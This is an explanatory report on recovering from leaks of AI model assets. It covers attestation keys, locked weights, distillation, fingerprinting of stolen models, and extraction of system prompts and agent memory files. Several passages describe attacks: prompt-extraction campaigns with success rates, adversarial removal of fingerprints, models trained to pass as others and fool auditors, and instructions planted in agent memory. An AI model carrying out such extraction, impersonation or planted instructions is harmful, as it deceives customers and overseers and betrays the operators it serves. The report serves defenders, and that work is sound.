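Designers often leave part of this danger out of their analysis. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting facts about large generative models, considers attackers who forge reports after learning a signing key but excludes physical attacks on the hardware. Researchers have published such attacks, including two listed in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's protected machines.

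When keys leak, the chip maker has to close the weakness, issue new keys and get relying parties to reject the old ones. AMD built a method for this into its server processors. Earlier versions signed reports with one fixed key per chip, which *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) describes as installed during manufacture. Newer ones use a *versioned* key, which the chip derives from a permanent secret seed and the version of its internal software (*firmware*). The recovery should go as follows:

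1. AMD repairs the firmware and gives it a higher version number.
2. The machine's owner installs it, and the chip derives a new signing key.
3. AMD certifies the new key.
4. Relying parties raise the lowest version they accept, so that reports signed with the old key fail.

This resembles a cancelable biometric template. The seed stays fixed, like the finger, and the version number changes. It works if only the derived key leaked. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* showed that an attacker could use software alone to extract the seed itself from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to use versioned keys.

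Someone who has the seed can also derive the key for the repaired firmware, so the ordinary recovery fails. The remaining option is to revoke the affected chips' certificates and replace the hardware. If nobody knows which chips' seeds have leaked, a cautious relying party has to reject the whole generation of chips. Restricting physical access to the servers would not prevent an attack that needs only software.

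A provider can limit the damage by accepting reports only from chips on its own list. A thief then has to extract a seed from one of those chips to forge a report. If the provider accepts any genuine Milan chip, the thief can buy one, extract its seed and forge reports with it. After a recovery, the operator should send the key server a report signed with an old key and confirm that the server releases nothing.

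### Models that need a secret to work

Encryption stops protecting weights once a machine decrypts them. Some researchers have therefore tried to make the weights themselves useless without a secret. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, use a small part of the model as the key:

1. In each layer, the program ranks the neurons (small calculating units) by the total size of their weights, ignoring plus and minus signs.
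2. It records the positions and values of the weights in the top 5%. These are the key.
3. It sets those weights to zero in the file that it distributes.
4. An authorised machine keeps the key in protected memory and puts the missing values back when it runs the model.

The table gives the share of pictures that an image-recognition model classified correctly. The last column gives that share after a thief without the key retrained the locked model on up to 20% of the original kind of data.

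| Test | With the key | Without the key | Best result after the thief's retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 kinds of clothing | 92.60% | 10.01% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 kinds of object | 91.26% | 10.00% | 26.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds of object | 88.88% | 1.02% | 6.1% |

Without the key, the model did no better than random guessing. In a similar test, models locked with three older methods scored between 76% and 87% without a key after their owners adapted them to CIFAR-100. The retraining had undone the lock. Wang and colleagues avoid this by updating only the weights in the key.

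Wang and colleagues' mathematical argument is weaker than their experiments. They prove that zeroing a fraction α of the weights in each of L layers multiplies the main term in an upper bound on output variance by at most (1 − α)^L. For 5% of the weights and 12 layers, that is about 0.54. A model whose outputs vary half as much could still give the right answer, so the proof does not establish that the lock works. The experiments covered image and text classifiers, and they acknowledge that the method may work less well on models that generate text.

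A thief who has both the locked file and the key can put the missing values back and get a complete model. Wang and colleagues suggest changing the key after each update so that an exposed key is useless against later versions. But their method leaves all the other weights unchanged, so inserting the old key into the new file should restore the old version. The new key therefore protects only the improvements. Wang and colleagues leave key rotation and revocation for future work.

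*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps a secret key in hardware. The method shuffles values inside one part of the model, and a chip with the right key puts them back in order. The paper tested this on four language models with four to eight billion weights. The original models answered 55% to 65% of questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but all four were unusable with wrong keys.

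Li and colleagues then gave an attacker access to a working copy and two hours per attempt. The attacker restored up to 86% of the shuffled neurons to their original places when there were 256 of them, and up to 38% when there were 8,192. These results assume that nobody can read the key from the chip. A thief who has the key can undo the shuffling in ordinary software, without the chip. Li and colleagues also concede that an attacker with enough computing power might train a replacement for the whole locked part.

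*LoREnc* (2026), which encrypts parts of a model and keeps the restoration keys in secure hardware, also leaves direct leaks of those keys outside its scope. Such locks can make theft harder because the thief needs both the model and the key, but they offer no way to recover once the thief has both.

Changing the secret frequently can help the attacker. Some systems disguise the weights before handing them to a fast but untrusted chip on the user's device, and regularly change the disguise. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that in several of these systems each new disguise gives the device's owner another view of the same weights, and combining the views helps to reconstruct a model that performs about as well as the original. Biometric systems have the same problem when a thief collects several records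 of one finger. Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise, but they tested it only against their existing attack, not one designed to defeat it.

The most drastic option in *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) is to build the weights permanently into a chip. Customers would have no file to copy, but replacing the model would require manufacturing new chips. A thief could also still steal the weights from the provider before production.

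### Three ways to reissue a model

"Reissuing a model" can mean anything from signing a file again to training a successor, and the costs differ enormously.

| What the provider issues | Cost | What it achieves against the old copy |
|---|---|---|
| A new signature on the same weights | Little computing, plus the work of distributing the new key | Nothing, since the hash is the same and the copy still passes |
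| A fine-tuned version with a new hash | Some training and a new round of tests, usually far less than the original training | Customers who check the hash can reject the old version, which still runs |
| A new model | RAND quotes $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra | The old copy still runs but loses value if the new model is better |

If customers can verify the hash, by downloading the model or receiving an attestation, fine-tuning prevents a thief from presenting the stolen version as the current one.

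Fine-tuning may also leave the official service vulnerable to attacks developed on the stolen weights. Wang and colleagues note that a thief can use a leaked model to design inputs that make the owner's service fail. Many of those inputs may also work on a lightly fine-tuned version, because it is still similar to the stolen one. The provider should test the new version against such attacks before releasing it. A model trained from scratch would probably share fewer weaknesses, but few providers could justify that cost for this reason alone. It makes more sense to bring forward a successor already in training.

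### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In *distillation*, the competitor sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. RAND included distillation among its 38 attack methods, though its experts were very uncertain how feasible the AI-specific attacks were.

In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory alleged that Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models, and that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. A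 Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's development, and none of the companies responded to requests for comment.

The providers' systems issued valid keys to the accounts the companies used and answered their questions as usual, so the companies did not need to break a credential. The advisory describes fraudulent accounts, single accounts used from many addresses, and intermediaries that removed identifying details from requests. A provider can cancel such an account, but the advisory reports that the operators switched automatically to another route when one closed. Rotating keys would not help either, because a new fraudulent account receives a new valid key. Better checks on who opens accounts and shared warnings between providers address the problem more directly.

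The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers without telling them. This could spoil the copiers' training data, but The Next Web points out that an innocent customer under suspicion would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. The practice would also weaken the provider's promise that anyone who reaches the official service gets the official model.

A distilled model imitates the original, so it may be worse. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that such copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of American models (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). He also warned that the copiers can strip out safety measures.

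The original provider's signing keys, certificates and weight hashes remain valid after distillation, so the provider has nothing to reissue. To prove the copying, it has to look for traces of its model in the suspected copy's behaviour.

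## Using model fingerprints to find stolen copies

A provider that suspects a service is running its stolen model can rarely inspect the service's weights, but it can usually ask the service questions like any other customer. Some fingerprints use features the model already has. For others, the provider trains secret *fingerprint pairs* into the model before release, each made up of a question and the unusual answer the model should give.

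### What a match proves

A match is evidence that the suspect model descends from the fingerprinted one. It does not prove theft, because a licensed customer's copy also matches. The provider should therefore check its contracts before accusing anyone. A match also cannot show that a service is official, because a stolen copy matches too.

Shared ancestry can also cause false matches. If two companies fine-tune the same open-weight model, a fingerprint read from the weights they both inherited may match both products, even though neither company copied the other. A company that builds on another's model can avoid this by training in its own prompt-response pairs, which the original model lacks.

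### Fingerprints that a model already has

An investigator who has the weights of both the original model and the suspected copy can compare them directly. *SELF* (2025) summarises the weights by their singular values and eigenvalues, which stay the same when a thief rearranges the weights in certain ways. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) instead records how a model's internal representation of a text changes from layer to layer. The resulting fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 MiB and still matched related models after fine-tuning, pruning (removing some weights), quantization (storing weights less precisely) and merging (combining the weights of two models).

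*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) fingerprints a model using the internal activity that accompanies a refusal. According to the paper, the method's main limitation is that it requires full access to the weights, since most commercial models are reachable only over the internet. The method suits a model hub, which holds the weights of everything people upload and could compare a new model with known ones.

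Without access to the suspect model's weights, the provider has to look for questions that its own model answers distinctively. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) limits the suspect to a fixed set of answers, because free text is hard to compare. Unrelated models share a lot of public knowledge, so agreement on ordinary facts isn't evidence of copying.

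Because a stolen copy has the same traits as the original, the provider can search its own model for new fingerprint questions of this kind at any time, even after a leak. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *iSeal* that anyone with access to a model can extract such features and claim to own it.

A dishonest service can also imitate a model's fingerprints. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes training one model to pass as another, which fooled four auditing methods across three model families while the trained model stayed useful. The experiments did not include the largest models. A similar style of answering is therefore weak evidence that one model derives from another, and customers can't rely on it to check that they are getting the model they paid for.

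### Making and training in fingerprint pairs

A secret pair is harder to imitate, because an outsider doesn't know what to imitate. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, make and use pairs as follows:

1. A language model writes the beginning of an ordinary English sentence, which serves as the question.
2. The model to be fingerprinted ranks every possible next word (strictly, every token) by probability. The program sets aside the likeliest words, which together account for 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random.
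3. The provider fine-tunes the model until it gives the chosen answer. After each training step it averages the weights with the original ones, and it mixes ordinary text into the training data. Both measures keep the model close to the original.
4. To check a suspect, the provider sends the question and looks for the chosen answer.

In one example, the prompt is "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role". Most models would continue with "in", but the fingerprinted one continues with "as enzymes in the body". This continuation also makes sense, so it is unlikely to look odd to anyone reading the logs.

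Earlier methods used random words as answers, which forced larger changes on the model. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues compared the two approaches by training 1,024 pairs into Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, and then fine-tuning it on other data:

| Answers | Measures to keep the model close to the original | Average benchmark score | Pairs that survived fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
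| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Unlikely but sensible | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Unlikely but sensible | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The last two rows show a trade-off. A provider that accepts a slightly worse model gets pairs that are harder to remove.

With all the measures in place, the model could hold 24,576 pairs without a significant loss of performance, whereas existing methods had embedded at most 100. Of 8,192 pairs trained into the model, more than 60% survived fine-tuning. Merging the model in equal parts with a related one left about 61% of 1,024 pairs intact. Adding a system prompt cut the share of recognised pairs from 99.2% to 55.1%, but training the pairs in with a variety of system prompts brought it back to 98.5%.

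### How long a reserve lasts

A suspect host sees every question the provider asks. It may not recognise a test at first, but Xiong and colleagues point out that in a lawsuit the provider has to reveal at least one question-and-answer pair. The host can then block that question, train the model not to give that answer, or pass the pair on to other thieves. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues therefore advise assuming that a pair becomes public and useless after one test.

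If a provider has a reserve of 1,000 pairs and uses 20 in each dispute, the reserve lasts for 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 disputes. A reserve of 24,576 pairs would last for 1,228.

Twenty pairs can be enough. If an unrelated model matches each pair with probability 0.01, independently of the others, the chance of five or more matches is

P(5 or more of 20) = Σ C(20, i) × 0.01ⁱ × 0.99²⁰⁻ⁱ, for i from 5 to 20, which is about 1.4 in a million.

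A true copy that has kept 60% of its pairs would match about 12, and would match fewer than five only about three times in 10,000.

These odds depend heavily on the figure of 0.01. In the experiments, the chosen answers had an average probability of 0.014 in the original model before training, and most unrelated models gave them a probability below 0.1. At 0.1, an innocent model would match five or more of the 20 pairs about 4% of the time, which is far too often to support an accusation of theft. Requiring ten matches would reduce this to about seven in a million, but the provider would miss about 13% of the copies that had kept 60% of their pairs.

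Nasery, Hayase and colleagues prove only that an unrelated model matches a pair with probability at most one in three, because the program picks each answer from three candidates. At that rate, an unrelated model would match six or seven of the 20 pairs on average. The matches may not be independent, since models trained on much the same text probably share some odd answers. A provider should therefore set its threshold by testing the pairs on many unrelated models. It should run those models on its own machines, because sending the questions to someone else's service would expose them.

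The provider loses the whole reserve at once if the intruder who took the weights also took the list of pairs. The provider should keep the list on a separate system from the weights and include it in the inventory after a break-in.

### Adding pairs after a leak

A provider can train new pairs into future versions of its model but not into the copy that the thief already has, so only the unused pairs in the old reserve are left for identifying that copy.

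New pairs in a lightly updated version are also easier to find. Someone with both versions can ask each the same questions, and a disagreement may reveal a new pair. Providers face the same problem when they send several customers copies with different pairs, hoping to trace a leak to one of them, because customers who pool their copies can compare the answers.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues answer this by letting the sets overlap. Suppose the provider makes 2,048 pairs and puts each one into each customer's copy with probability 0.243. Every copy then has about 498 pairs, and any two copies share about 121. To trace a leak, the provider asks the leaked copy all the questions. For each fingerprint answer it receives, it adds a point to every copy that contains that pair. The leaked copy scores about 498 and the others about 121.

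In simulations with 2,048 copies and three customers working together, this method identified at least one culprit almost every time when there were more than 2,048 pairs. It assumes that the three must give the fingerprint answer whenever all their copies agree on it. It also uses up the whole reserve in one investigation, though a provider that can cancel the culprit's contract may think that worthwhile.

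### What a hostile host can do

Fine-tuning and merging damage fingerprints by accident. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked what happens when the host tries to defeat them. They assumed that the host has the weights and knows how the fingerprinting method works, but does not know the secret pairs and has no other model of the same quality. They tested ten methods, including the one Nasery had helped to design, with four classes of attack:

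- suppressing answers that look like fingerprint answers;
- detecting answers of which the model is unusually confident, so that the host needs to suppress only those;
- refusing questions that don't look like natural language;
- learning the statistical pattern that fingerprint answers share.

The success rate is the share of fingerprint questions that no longer identified the model. It was 100% for eight of the methods, 94% for one called EditMF and 65% for a method based on watermarks. In most cases the model lost less than 10% of its benchmark performance.

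The attacks' success rates depend on how strictly the provider compares answers. If the provider accepts the expected answer anywhere in the reply instead of only at the start, the host has to interfere more. Under this looser check, the attacks' success rate against FPEdit, one of the eight methods with a rate of 100%, fell to about 90%, and they reduced performance by about 10%. When the provider asked each EditMF question in four different wordings, the success rate fell to about 70% on one model but stayed near 95% on another.

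A 95% failure rate can still leave the provider with enough matches to prove its case. If it asks all 1,000 questions in its reserve and 95% fail, the remaining 50 matches are far more than the ten it would expect from an unrelated model with a 0.01 probability of matching each question. The provider would have its proof, but no pairs left for the next dispute. At a 100% failure rate, it would have no matches to use as proof. New pairs of the same kind would not help, because these attacks don't depend on the host having seen a question before.

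Nasery, Contente and colleagues recommend building fingerprints from natural questions, answers that don't stand out in the model's probabilities, checks that don't require exact wording, and question-and-answer pairs that reveal nothing about each other. They tested chat models with up to about eight billion weights, so the results may differ for models that are larger, reason at length or use tools.

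### Newer methods

A fingerprint that survives a leak should meet the three biometric criteria, adapted to this use. It is renewable if the provider can keep making new tests for a copy already stolen. It is unlinkable if disclosing one test does not help anyone find or defeat the next. It is hard to forge if nobody can make an unrelated model match it.

#### Watermarking a whole topic

*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) replaces secret questions with a whole subject or language, such as French. Whenever the model answers in that domain, it leaves a *watermark*, a statistical pattern in its choice of words. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words differently at each step, and training makes the model slightly favour the green ones. To check for the watermark, the provider asks many questions, joins the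 answers and counts the green words.

If chance alone would make a share γ of the words green, and the provider finds a share g among n words, the strength of the evidence is roughly

Z = (g − γ) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ) ÷ n)

If half the words would be green by chance and the host has weakened the watermark until only 51% are, one 200-word answer gives a Z-score of 0.28, which is no evidence of a watermark. A thousand such answers pooled give 8.9, which chance would almost never produce.

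Gloaguen and colleagues used 1,000 questions per check, which cost about $0.20 at GPT-5 prices. They detected the watermark in all three models they tested, under 25 common conditions and against five attacks aimed at their method. The 65% success rate in the attack study was for an earlier version. That rate was also based on individual answers, so the provider might still have detected the copy by combining many of them.

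The provider can write new French questions indefinitely, but a dispute reveals the domain. A host can then block all French, though it loses customers who speak the language. The provider can't move the watermark in the stolen copy to another domain. Watermarks have an advantage over pairs when a competitor has distilled a model, because the competitor is unlikely to have asked any secret questions. Earlier research cited by Nasery, Hayase and colleagues found that a watermark can pass to a model trained on watermarked answers.

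#### Keeping the secret outside the model

iSeal (Xiong et al.) keeps part of the fingerprint outside the model's weights. A registration authority generates a secret key, which sets up an *encoder*, a small program that scrambles text. The provider trains its model to recover the original text from the scrambled version. In a dispute, a judge scrambles a new text, sends it to the suspect model and measures how closely the reply resembles the original. An error-correcting code allows for some changes to the reply.

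The iSeal paper reports successful verification on 12 models with up to 13 billion weights, against more than ten attacks. The judge uses a different text for each check, so training the model to forget one disclosed example did not remove the fingerprint. If the encoder stays secret, iSeal comes closest to being renewable.

It assumes an honest judge and an honest authority, which someone would have to set up. The proof that disclosing a few examples reveals nothing useful assumes a linear encoder, which most of the experiments used. Linear calculations are generally easy to reconstruct from enough examples, so the protection may weaken as disputes disclose more of them. The scrambled questions also don't look like natural language, a weakness that was exploited against other methods in the attack study.

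#### Looking for a missing answer

In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose 100 questions that a model answers confidently and train it to stop giving those answers. A suspected copy matches if it doesn't give the expected answers, so suppressing answers would only strengthen the match.

All 100 questions worked at first, but fewer matched after ordinary fine-tuning. After 1,000 training steps, 82% to 87% still matched, depending on how the researchers measured it. After 20,000 steps, 18% to 23% did.

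ForgetMark is also easy to forge, since a model that never knew an answer looks the same as one that has forgotten it. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing questions with very predictable answers, and report almost no false matches. But a dishonest accuser could choose obscure questions instead, so a judge should confirm that unrelated models give the expected answers.

#### Correcting errors across many questions

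Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*, describe SimPrint, which hides an eight-character signature in the answers to 192 ordinary questions with two possible answers each. The original model already gives about half the required answers, and the provider edits the weights to change the rest. The answers form 24 groups of eight. If e groups contain a wrong answer and r groups have one missing, the provider can still recover the signature as long as

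2e + r ≤ 16

Recovery can therefore tolerate eight wrong groups out of 24, or 16 incomplete ones. One wrong answer makes its whole group wrong, so even a small share of wrong answers can exceed this limit. In one setting, the model gave 90.6% of the answers correctly and recovery still failed. If the errors fell at random, about 13 groups would have contained at least one.

With suitable settings, SimPrint worked every time on three models after fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and merging, and average benchmark accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. In the same tests, iSeal and the semantic watermark failed completely after merging. On one model, iSeal succeeded only 10% of the time before any changes, far less often than its inventors reported. Hong and colleagues were comparing their own method with its rivals, so someone without a stake should repeat the tests.

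SimPrint survives accidental damage well, but each check uses all 192 questions. After one dispute, the host knows the entire fingerprint and can defeat it by blocking fewer than a tenth of the questions.

*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) proposes training a model to use certain sentence structures whenever it discusses a chosen topic. To check a suspected copy, the provider asks it natural questions on that topic that were kept out of training. If the model reliably uses the same structures in answers to unfamiliar questions, the provider could keep writing new questions after a theft, although a host that learned the topic could block it.

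#### How the methods compare

| Method | New tests for a copy already stolen? | Does one dispute expose later tests? | Hard to forge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions found in an unmodified model | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| Secret pairs | No, only the unused reserve | Only the pairs used, unless the host finds a pattern | Yes, if a secret key determines the answers |
| Semantic watermark | Yes, within the same domain | Yes, it reveals the domain | Yes, if the provider fixed the key in advance |
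| iSeal | Yes, while the encoder is secret | Probably little at first | Yes, if the authority is honest |
| ForgetMark | No, only questions held back | Yes, if the provider asks all 100 | No |
| SimPrint | No | Yes, all 192 questions | Yes, if the provider fixed the questions and signature in advance |

None of these methods passes all three tests without a secret or a trusted third party. Most providers should probably combine a large reserve of pairs with a watermark, because a host would then have to defeat two different kinds of test.

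### False claims of ownership

A dishonest accuser can also use a fingerprint to make a false claim of theft. In SimPrint, for instance, a secret rule determines which answer to each question stands for 0 and which for 1. Hong and colleagues point out that someone who could choose this rule after questioning a rival's model could extract any signature they liked from it.

Before releasing a model, its owner can publish a *commitment*, the hash of a secret document, with a date from an outside timestamping service. The hash fixes the document's contents without revealing them. If a thief trains a new fingerprint into a stolen copy and claims to have made the model, the real owner's commitment will be older than any the thief can produce, because the thief could not have committed to the model before obtaining it.

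Registering a fingerprint early doesn't stop a false claim that the accuser prepared in advance. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), Liu, Zhang and colleagues created inputs that caused many independently trained image models to make the same mistakes. An accuser could register such inputs as a fingerprint and later match it to someone else's model, even one that didn't exist when the fingerprint was registered. The false claims succeeded against every method the researchers tested, including in a trial on Amazon's Rekognition. *FIT-Print* (2025) also describes genuine, early registrations whose fingerprints match other people's models.

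Having the weights doesn't rule out fraud either. *SELF* warns that with HuRef, an earlier method, an accuser can choose input text that makes unrelated models look alike.

Liu and colleagues explain that a judge can make false claims harder by requiring more matches, but this also helps real thieves escape. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues suggest calculating each answer from the question and a secret key, so that the accuser can't pick convenient answers. The judge should also try the disclosed question-and-answer pairs on unrelated models, because pairs that match those models too aren't evidence of copying.

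*Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) sets out what to commit to. It concerns models that analyse networks, but its rules would suit language models too. Adapted to fingerprint pairs, the procedure before release is:

1. Write down the pairs, the secret key, the scoring rule, the number of matches required, the results on unrelated models and the hash of the fingerprinted model.
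2. Add a long random number, so that nobody can guess the contents and check the guess against the hash.
3. Make a separate commitment for each batch of, say, 20 pairs, each with its own random number. A single commitment to all 1,000 would force the provider to reveal the whole reserve in the first dispute.
4. Have an outside service timestamp the hashes, and store the documents away from the weights.

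In a dispute, an auditor checks the disclosed batch against its hash and applies the original threshold. If both parties' fingerprints match, or the required commitment is missing, the result is inconclusive. Even if only one party's fingerprint matches, the auditor should also check training records, signatures and licences. Gloaguen and colleagues expect a real owner to have records of training data and computing use that an impostor would find hard to produce.

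### Use in real disputes

A model fingerprint has led to the withdrawal of a copied model at least once. In 2024 a Stanford project team released Llama3-V without saying that it derived from a Chinese model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Nasery, Contente and colleagues report that members of the public compared the two models' answers, and that this scrutiny eventually led to Llama3-V's withdrawal. The team apologised, so nobody had to prove the copying in court.

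It is unclear whether any court has relied on a model fingerprint, or whether hosts and providers routinely use fingerprints to decide on takedowns. Gloaguen and colleagues wrote that no precedent had settled whether the licences on open-weight models are enforceable. A provider that finds a match should therefore treat it as a reason to investigate and to ask the host for records, and should not expect to win a case on the match alone.

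## Replacing a leaked system prompt or memory file

Much of an AI product's recognisable character comes from its system prompt, and two products that run on the same weights may differ in little besides their prompts. OpenAI lets outsiders build *custom GPTs*, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and sometimes their own files and tools. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) reports that people have created over 3 million of them, and *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) attributes their strength in particular fields to their prompts.

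A system prompt is useless as a credential, because a service that accepted knowledge of it as proof of identity would have to trust anyone who had extracted it from the product.

### How often prompts leak

Users can often obtain a prompt by asking for it in the right way. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini tested 363 models available through the model marketplace OpenRouter in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026). They put a random 16-character code in each model's prompt and told the model never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to get the code. The agent succeeded with 296 models (82%) and failed with 50. The other 17 were unavailable or unsuitable.

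The newest models did much better. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash were among the 50, and about 2,700 conversations late in the campaign produced only one more code. But a failed attempt doesn't prove a model is safe from others. The test may also exaggerate the danger to real secrets, since a model might be less likely to reveal something recognisable as a password than a meaningless code.

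*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) reports that over 98.8% of 10,000 custom GPTs leaked their instructions, as did 77.5% of those with some defence. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs leaked theirs.

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports success in extracting system prompts from all 41 commercial models tested. The researchers usually had no true prompt for comparison, so they counted an attempt as successful if repeated answers agreed closely. A model that kept inventing the same rules would also have counted as a success. In one case, they could compare the extracted text with a prompt in the program files of Anthropic's Claude Code, and it scored 0.94 for similarity in meaning.

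*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that extraction works less well when prompts are longer and more structured, and when users see only part of the output. Prompts are still extracted, though, and Serpa and colleagues point to public collections that contain those of Cursor, Devin and more than 30 other AI products.

An operator should therefore write every prompt on the assumption that it will become public. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from the software security nonprofit OWASP, advises developers to keep passwords, keys and access rules out of prompts. One of its examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt mentions a $5,000 daily transaction limit. If only the prompt enforces the limit, a customer may be able to talk the model out of it, but knowing the limit doesn't help an attacker exceed it when the payment system enforces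 it.

### The OpenClaw theft of February 2026

OpenClaw, the open-source agent with the SOUL.md file, runs on its owner's computer and can use the owner's email, files and payment accounts. A second file, MEMORY.md, stores what the agent has learned. *ASTELD* (2026) explains that the agent loads both files at startup.

On 13 February 2026, malware copied one victim's OpenClaw folder, according to Paubox's *First infostealer malware caught stealing OpenClaw AI agent credentials*. Hudson Rock, the security company that discovered the theft, found that the malware took the folder during a general search for certain file extensions and folder names, and had no feature aimed at OpenClaw. The company's technology chief, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer that dates from 2018. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets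 OpenClaw to Loot Victim's Digital Life* notes that security experts had already criticised OpenClaw for storing secrets as plain text.

| Stolen | What a thief can do with it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway token | Connect to the agent from outside if its port is open, or pose as the owner's software | Revoke the token and close the port |
| The device's private key | Sign messages as the owner's device, and possibly reach linked cloud services | Remove the old device and pair again with a new key |
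| "Soul" file | Learn which actions the agent takes without asking | Rewrite the rules |
| Memory files | Read the owner's personal history | None for the history itself |

The owner first has to remove the malware or move to a clean computer. Under OpenClaw's *Operator incident response*, the owner then stops the Gateway, the program through which other software reaches the agent, and closes it to outside connections. Next, the owner replaces the Gateway's token, the secrets on any other machine that can call it, and the keys for outside services such as Slack or the model provider.

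Stopping the Gateway first also protects against a flaw that OSV's *CVE-2026-41356* (2026) describes. Before version 2026.3.31, replacing a device's token did not close its open connections, so a thief who was already connected could stay connected.

OpenClaw's guide has no step for a stolen device key, although the key matters as much as the token. According to OpenClaw's security documentation, software that connects over a network must be paired even if it has the shared token. That might stop a thief who has only the token, but in this case the thief also had the key of an already paired device.

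The owner should update OpenClaw before pairing again. According to OSV's *GHSA-7h7g-x2px-94hj*, the setup code for pairing contained the shared Gateway token or password in versions up to 2026.3.11, so anyone who found the code in a chat or screenshot could recover the token or password. An owner who paired a device with one of these versions after the theft might have leaked the new token immediately.

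The stolen soul file instructed the agent to be "bold with internal actions" such as reading and organising. Someone who knows this can guess which requests the agent will carry out without asking. Rewriting the file makes that knowledge out of date, especially if the new version requires the owner's approval for more actions.

Hudson Rock expects that the stolen memory files contained daily logs, private messages and calendar entries, which nobody can take back. The owner can search a copy of the files for passwords and account details, replace the ones that can be replaced, and warn the people whose messages were included. Deleting old memories only limits what a future thief could find. The published accounts don't report what this thief did with the files.

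Hudson Rock predicted that criminals would soon build tools specifically for such agents. In September 2026 attackers took over the release process of MemTensor, which makes memory software for agents, and put malware into its OpenClaw plugin. ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports that the malware ran when the Gateway started or the agent recalled a memory, and that it stole cloud keys and access tokens. An owner who reinstalled one of the infected versions while recovering from another theft would have had the new credentials stolen too.

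### Leave it, reword it, strip it or publish it

If a leaked prompt contains only a role and a tone of voice, the operator can keep using it. OWASP argues that the disclosure is not the real risk, and that attackers can work out many of a product's rules by using it. A new prompt would probably leak the same way, and any change in wording can alter the product's behaviour and require new tests.

Rewording makes sense when the leak exposed a particular weakness. For example, a prompt might permit detailed answers about dangerous subjects in an educational setting. Zheng and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows this can construct such a setting, so the operator should change that exception.

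The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) argues that ordering a model never to reveal its prompt, as operators are often tempted to do, makes the model evasive with honest users and doesn't stop a determined attacker. Zheng and colleagues measured the benefit of such orders on four leading models. A simple order reduced the quality of the extracted text by 6%, and a longer one that described known attacks reduced it by 18.4%.

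If the prompt contained a key or password, the operator has to revoke it at the service that issued it, because deleting it from the prompt leaves the thief's copy working. The operator should also move access rules into ordinary software that checks each action. This takes more work than rewording the prompt, but it is the only one of the four choices that makes the next leak less harmful.

The operator can also publish the prompt. Google and OpenAI include the prompts for their coding agents, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, in the agents' open source code. Anthropic began publishing the prompts of its Claude apps in 2024. xAI published Grok's in May 2025, after someone changed the chatbot's prompt without authorisation. It said the public would be able to review every change, which it hoped would strengthen trust in Grok.

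Publishing the prompt also gives users an authentic text to compare with supposed leaks, but it doesn't prove that the service is running that text. A customer who needs proof would want an attestation that includes the prompt's hash.

Publishing a system prompt saves attackers the work of extracting it and can show them the model's priorities and the exceptions to its safety rules. It also makes the product easier to copy. A large provider loses little from copying, because its product depends on a model that competitors don't have. But the prompt may be most of what makes up a custom GPT, and keeping it private at least delays imitators. None of the arguments for publication apply to memory files, which contain other people's information.

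### When the intruder could also write

An intruder who could change the files as well as copy them may have left instructions in them, and an operator who restores the agent from those files also restores the instructions. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes how this works in agents like OpenClaw, which store memory and configuration as plain files and don't check whether anyone has altered them. At the next startup, the agent treats an added passage as its own writing.

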